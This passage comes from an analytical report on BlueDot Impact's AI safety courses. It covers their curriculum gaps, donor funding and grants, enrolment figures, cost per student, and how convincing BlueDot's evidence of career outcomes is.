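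His main criticism was that much discussion of AGI strategy assumes strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated government, which many countries lack. For example, early-warning systems cannot detect outbreaks in regions without disease monitoring. He thought this was strategically weak as well as unfair. BlueDot does not appear to have replied, and no lesson title in the revised curriculum refers to poorer countries. The governance course is similarly limited, since it draws heavily on American examples, with others from Britain, the EU and China.

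BlueDot has been open about some of what AGI Strategy leaves out. Ang told applicants that it does not cover bias in hiring tools, measures of fairness or the full range of AI's current social effects, and that it would not help them comply with the EU AI Act. She suggested other courses for those subjects. A longer course might have left them out too, but the lack of a project phase is more clearly a result of the course's short length. An action plan, or the one-page summary that BlueDot had added as an option by April 2026, takes far less work than a 20-hour project and gives an employer less to judge.

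BlueDot publishes the curriculum, so people can also study it without getting a place. Ang said people should still apply because participants join a community of more than 8,000 people and can get grants and individual advice. She said little about the discussions, which participants in the long courses had rated among the most valuable parts. The Nigerian participant also said the community was the main thing someone would miss by studying alone, but he was still working out how useful it was and felt that it favoured certain kinds of people and places. He nevertheless recommended joining a cohort.

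Some rejected applicants organise their own discussions. After BlueDot turned him down for a cohort, Dillan advertised two independent groups in *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, to run in the week of 31 August 2026. They would cover one unit a day in hour-long meetings, half the length of BlueDot's sessions. BlueDot allows such groups as long as organisers credit BlueDot and do not present the course as BlueDot's own.

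Reactions to the technical course are also favourable but scarce. A software engineer wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the course had filled many gaps in his knowledge and that its interpretability unit had changed what he was working on. BlueDot's own testimonials are less informative. It advertises both the technical course and the project sprint with the same sentence of praise from Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models.

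## Funding, enrolment and evidence of results

Donors paid for BlueDot's courses, which allowed it to offer them free. The main donor in this period was Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. While BlueDot was replacing its long courses, Open Philanthropy gave it a large grant, halved that grant, and then gave it a much larger one.

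### Grants and fundraising

Open Philanthropy first supported BlueDot in June 2022. A year later it recommended another £300,000 (about $389,000), according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*.

In June 2024, BlueDot Impact sought $5 million for its 2024–2026 budget in its *Case for Support*. It hoped for one gift of more than $2 million, two or three of $700,000 to $1 million that would each pay for a course for a year, and a few smaller ones for single rounds. In August, Open Philanthropy recommended £3,867,018 (about $4.98 million) over two years, almost the whole amount BlueDot had sought.

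The grant was cut in February 2025 to $2,468,511, within 1% of half its original size, according to *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024), a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Neither funder appears to have explained the cut. Open Philanthropy may have paid for the first year and planned to replace the second with a new grant, but Good Ventures still describes the reduced grant as lasting two years, which counts against that explanation. BlueDot's five-day alignment and governance courses stopped at the end of February 2025, though there is no evidence that the cut was the reason.

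Open Philanthropy then recommended a grant of $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures. The award dates from 2025, but the month is uncertain. BlueDot Impact's job advert *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, which promised the first offers in early August 2025, said that BlueDot had raised $10 million and planned to raise at least $25 million by 2027. The grant was therefore probably not public when BlueDot wrote the advert. BlueDot later told applicants in *Work with us* that it had "just raised an additional $25M".

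Spread evenly over three years, the new grant is worth about $8.5 million a year. That is 3.4 times the yearly value of the 2024 grant as first announced, and about seven times its yearly value after the cut, if the smaller sum covered two years. BlueDot had told job applicants that it planned to raise $30 million in 2025, and the new grant brought it close to that target.

All these grants were for general support, so BlueDot could spend them as it saw fit. They show that its main funder was willing to back it through the redesign, but not that the funder preferred short courses to long ones. In 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that BlueDot ran online courses to help people increase the impact of their careers, but in 2025 it wrote that BlueDot's mission was to build the workforce needed for transformative AI. The later description fits an organisation that does more than teach, though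 it is also close to BlueDot's own wording at the time.

By late 2026, BlueDot Impact reported having raised $71 million in total, up from the $34 million it had reported about two months after launching AGI Strategy. The additional $37 million or so probably arrived after the first few months of 2026. The recruiter Jack & Jill still called BlueDot "$25M funded" in a 30 March listing, *Head of Talent ($150–200k) at BlueDot Impact* (2026), and BlueDot gave its total as $35 million in a summary of its website that year. BlueDot does not appear to have named the source of the new money.

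The $71 million BlueDot had raised is a poor guide to what its courses cost, because it also funds grants and other programmes. By late 2026, BlueDot had awarded $12.6 million in grants for career changes and new projects, equivalent to 18% of the total. It also runs in-person programmes and was planning to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

### How many people took the courses

BlueDot has published yearly figures in two places, its June 2024 appeal and the history on its *About us* page.

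| Year | June 2024 appeal | *About us*, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No figure | 400 |
| 2023 | 800 | 900 |
| 2024 | About 3,000 (planned) | 3,500 |
| 2025 | About 5,000 (planned) | No figure |

BlueDot Impact has also given running totals, mostly in job adverts and on course pages. The figure for the start of 2026 comes from its advert *Head of Operations*, which describes the $25 million as raised in 2025 and the San Francisco office as due to open in the first quarter of 2026.

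| Date | Total trained since BlueDot began | Where BlueDot gave it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2,000 | Fundraising appeal |
| Mid-2025 | About 5,000 | Blog post and job adverts |
| Around the start of 2026 | Over 6,000 | Job advert |
| Late 2026 | Over 10,000 | *About us* |
| December 2026 | 12,000 | AGI Strategy course page |

BlueDot seems to have trained far fewer people in 2025 than its target of 5,000. The yearly figures add up to 4,800 people by the end of 2024. A year later, BlueDot claimed a total of a little over 6,000, which implies that it trained between 1,200 and 2,200 people in 2025.

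The starting figure of 3,500 for 2024 may be a running total. BlueDot gave the same number as its total when it merged its websites in 2025, and the 2026 entry in the same history, "Trained over 10,000 people", is clearly cumulative. If the 3,500 is a total, BlueDot trained more people in 2025, perhaps 2,500 to 3,500, but missed its 2024 plan. It would have needed a total of 8,500 to meet its 2025 plan, and in April 2026 Li-Lian Ang still described a community of just over 8,000.

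The redesign may explain much of the shortfall. BlueDot had expected to design five to ten new courses in 2025 and hire more full-time facilitators. Instead, it had stopped three of its five-day courses by the end of March, and by September it was taking applications only for AGI Strategy. It had five full-time staff that summer.

Enrolment grew much faster once the new courses ran every month. If the totals are comparable, BlueDot trained almost 6,000 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Shorter courses and more frequent starts probably helped, but BlueDot also had far more money and grew from eight staff to 20. The published numbers are not enough to separate the effects of these changes, and they are not always current. For example, the website summary that gave $35 million as the amount raised still listed only "over 5,000" people trained.

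It is also unclear whom BlueDot counts as trained. Its *About us* page says that over 10,000 people have taken its cohort-based courses, which would exclude anyone who took only the self-paced course, The Future of AI. But in its 2025 advert for a governance specialist, BlueDot said it planned to "train" about 100,000 people a year by 2027 through The Future of AI. On the page for AGI Strategy, it claims both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. The larger number could include self-paced learners, or it could be more recent.

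People counted as "trained" did not necessarily finish a course. In its study of the 2022 alignment course, BlueDot counted everyone it had offered a place. In the March 2024 round, only 39% of participants attended the final project session, so the number admitted could be far higher than the number who completed the whole course.

The goal of 100,000 learners a year is not comparable with any of the earlier targets because The Future of AI took only two hours when BlueDot set the goal. In total, 100,000 learners would spend as much time studying as 8,000 people on AGI Strategy. BlueDot does not appear to have published enrolment figures for The Future of AI. If the 12,000 includes its learners, BlueDot is far from the goal.

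### Cost per student

BlueDot spent about £440 per student on the 2022 alignment course and £1,200 in 2023, and it expected to spend £550 in 2024. It did not explain the rise in 2023, though it was also launching courses in governance and biosecurity that year. Most of the expected fall depended on growth. BlueDot planned to teach 3,000 people in 2024, up from 800 in 2023, which at those rates would raise total spending by about 70%, from £960,000 to £1.65 million.

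In 2022, two BlueDot Impact staff spent two weeks evaluating applications, and one person then worked full-time for three months on course logistics. By May 2024, according to BlueDot Impact, software handled most of this work, and logistics took about a fifth of one person's time. BlueDot had also begun to employ teaching fellows, who worked at least half-time and led five to ten courses each, because it had struggled to find enough good facilitators in 2022.

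BlueDot does not appear to have said whether it reached £550. The nearest later figure is the "roughly £600 per participant" it quoted for its economics course in 2025. Participants could choose to pay at the end, and BlueDot used these payments to subsidise later places. The £600 figure was for the nine-week version, which included a project phase. BlueDot has given no figure for the five-day courses or AGI Strategy.

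AGI Strategy should need less facilitator time per participant than the economics course. The economics course had five two-hour discussions and four project meetings of one to two hours, for groups of about six. That comes to between 2.3 and 3 hours per participant, assuming that project groups were the same size. AGI Strategy has ten hours of discussion for groups of about nine, or 1.1 hours per participant. Administrative work won't fall in the same way, because BlueDot has to find, assess and schedule each person whether the course lasts five days or thirteen weeks.

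### The study of the 2022 alignment course

BlueDot Impact's most detailed evidence on careers is its May 2024 study of what happened to the 342 people offered places on a course that began in January 2022. The course had received 450 applications. Two of BlueDot's future founders ran it before BlueDot existed as an organisation, using a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

Staff estimated from the application forms, which included CVs and career plans, that 18 people (5%) had been working on AI safety when they were accepted. They then checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and other writing for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent out a survey in January 2024. They counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot reported this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

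BlueDot divided the additional 105 people into two groups:

| Plans when they applied | People | Share of the 342 | What BlueDot believed the course did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest in an AI safety career, or no career plan | 20 | 6% | Led most of them into the field |
| Wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans | 85 | 25% | Helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them |

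Even by BlueDot's account, most of the increase consisted of people who already wanted to enter the field. The course may still have been valuable if it helped them get useful jobs sooner, but BlueDot did not estimate how much time it saved them.

The claim about the other 20 is stronger, and BlueDot overstated it slightly. In the body of the post, it said that most of the 20 would not have been working in AI safety without the course, but in the conclusion it said this of all 20. Its evidence was their original plans and their survey answers. Plans made in January 2022 are a weak guide because public interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release that November, and some people with no plans to work on AI would have changed their minds anyway. Survey answers are not much better, because someone who enjoyed a course and later moved into the field may sincerely credit the course but cannot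 know what they would otherwise have done.

To measure the effect of the course, BlueDot would have needed to know what happened to similar people who did not take it. It could have started with the 108 applicants it did not offer a place. Their applications were presumably weaker, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but if a fifth of them had also entered the field, the 36% would look much less impressive. A better method would be to admit borderline applicants at random and follow both those admitted and those not. BlueDot has turned away enough people since then to do this, and because it runs its courses every month, it could offer those not admitted a place later.

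The study also could not compare people who completed the course with people who dropped out. BlueDot had no reliable attendance records for 2022, because it had relied on a form that facilitators mostly ignored. The study called the 123 people "graduates", though some may have attended only a few sessions.

Even with these problems, the course looks like good value. At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20 people BlueDot thought it had redirected. If it redirected only five, the cost was about £30,000 each, still less than a typical year's salary for the work they went on to do. This helps explain why a funder might support BlueDot without a controlled study.

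The study is much weaker evidence about AGI Strategy. BlueDot expected its current work to have more impact because it thought its courses had improved since 2022, when the curriculum was a fixed reading list and facilitators had only a few open-ended discussion questions. That was a reasonable guess about the long courses of 2024. AGI Strategy also has better teaching materials than the 2022 course, but it leaves out the project, covers strategy more than technical alignment, and serves a much larger and more varied group of people. Early participants may also have been unusually committed, since few people had heard of AI safety in January 2022.

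BlueDot's own estimates suggest that the 2022 rate could not have lasted. If 36% of the 12,000 people it has trained were working full-time on AI safety, that would be more than 4,000 people. But in a podcast BlueDot published in October 2026, Dewi Erwan, now its chief executive, estimated that the whole field had two to three thousand. Although the comparison is a little unfair, because many of the 12,000 finished recently and some took biosecurity courses, the share must be well below 36%.

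### Later claims about jobs

In 2025, BlueDot told blog readers and job applicants that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs". That would be 20%, a plausible fall from the 2022 figure, but BlueDot did not define a high-impact job or explain its count. The number covers biosecurity and policy as well as technical AI safety, and may include people who had such jobs before they took a course, so it does not measure how many people BlueDot moved into the field.

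BlueDot's figure of 1,000 graduates in "high-impact" jobs is also high for the size of the field. Later that year, BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, so its graduates would have made up half the field if all 1,000 jobs were in AI safety. That is possible, since BlueDot called its courses the main route from interest in AI safety to working on it, but it was more likely using a broad definition of "high-impact".

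BlueDot's later wording is more modest. In 2026, it told applicants to its technical course that it had trained more than 10,000 people, with "100s" now working on making AI go well. Its AGI Strategy page says only that "many" alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and dozens of other organisations. Taken literally, these statements would mean that the number of graduates in relevant jobs fell while the total number of graduates doubled. A narrower definition of relevant work is a more likely explanation than a mass departure from the field, but BlueDot does not appear to have explained the change.

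BlueDot had also planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles in 2025 alone. It probably missed that target, since it wrote only "100s" a year later. It does not appear to have reported how many people it placed, or what share of graduates were in such jobs at a set time, such as six months, after a course. It ought to have some of this information, since the governance specialists it advertised for in 2025 were to spend 30% of their time finding positions for graduates and tracking what they did next.

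The closest thing to a published result for AGI Strategy is a description of who took it. Two months after the launch, BlueDot reported that the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. BlueDot had invited a handful of them to its incubator weeks and had given out $130,000 in grants for work on AI insurance and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It launched the course alongside a $1 million fund, which would have appealed to founders whatever the course's length, though a five-day course may well suit them better than a thirteen-week one.

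The grants will also make future results harder to interpret. BlueDot now pays some people to change careers, introduces others to employers and helps a few to start organisations. If more of its graduates work on AI safety, the reason could be the course, the money, the introductions or BlueDot's skill at choosing people who would have done so anyway.
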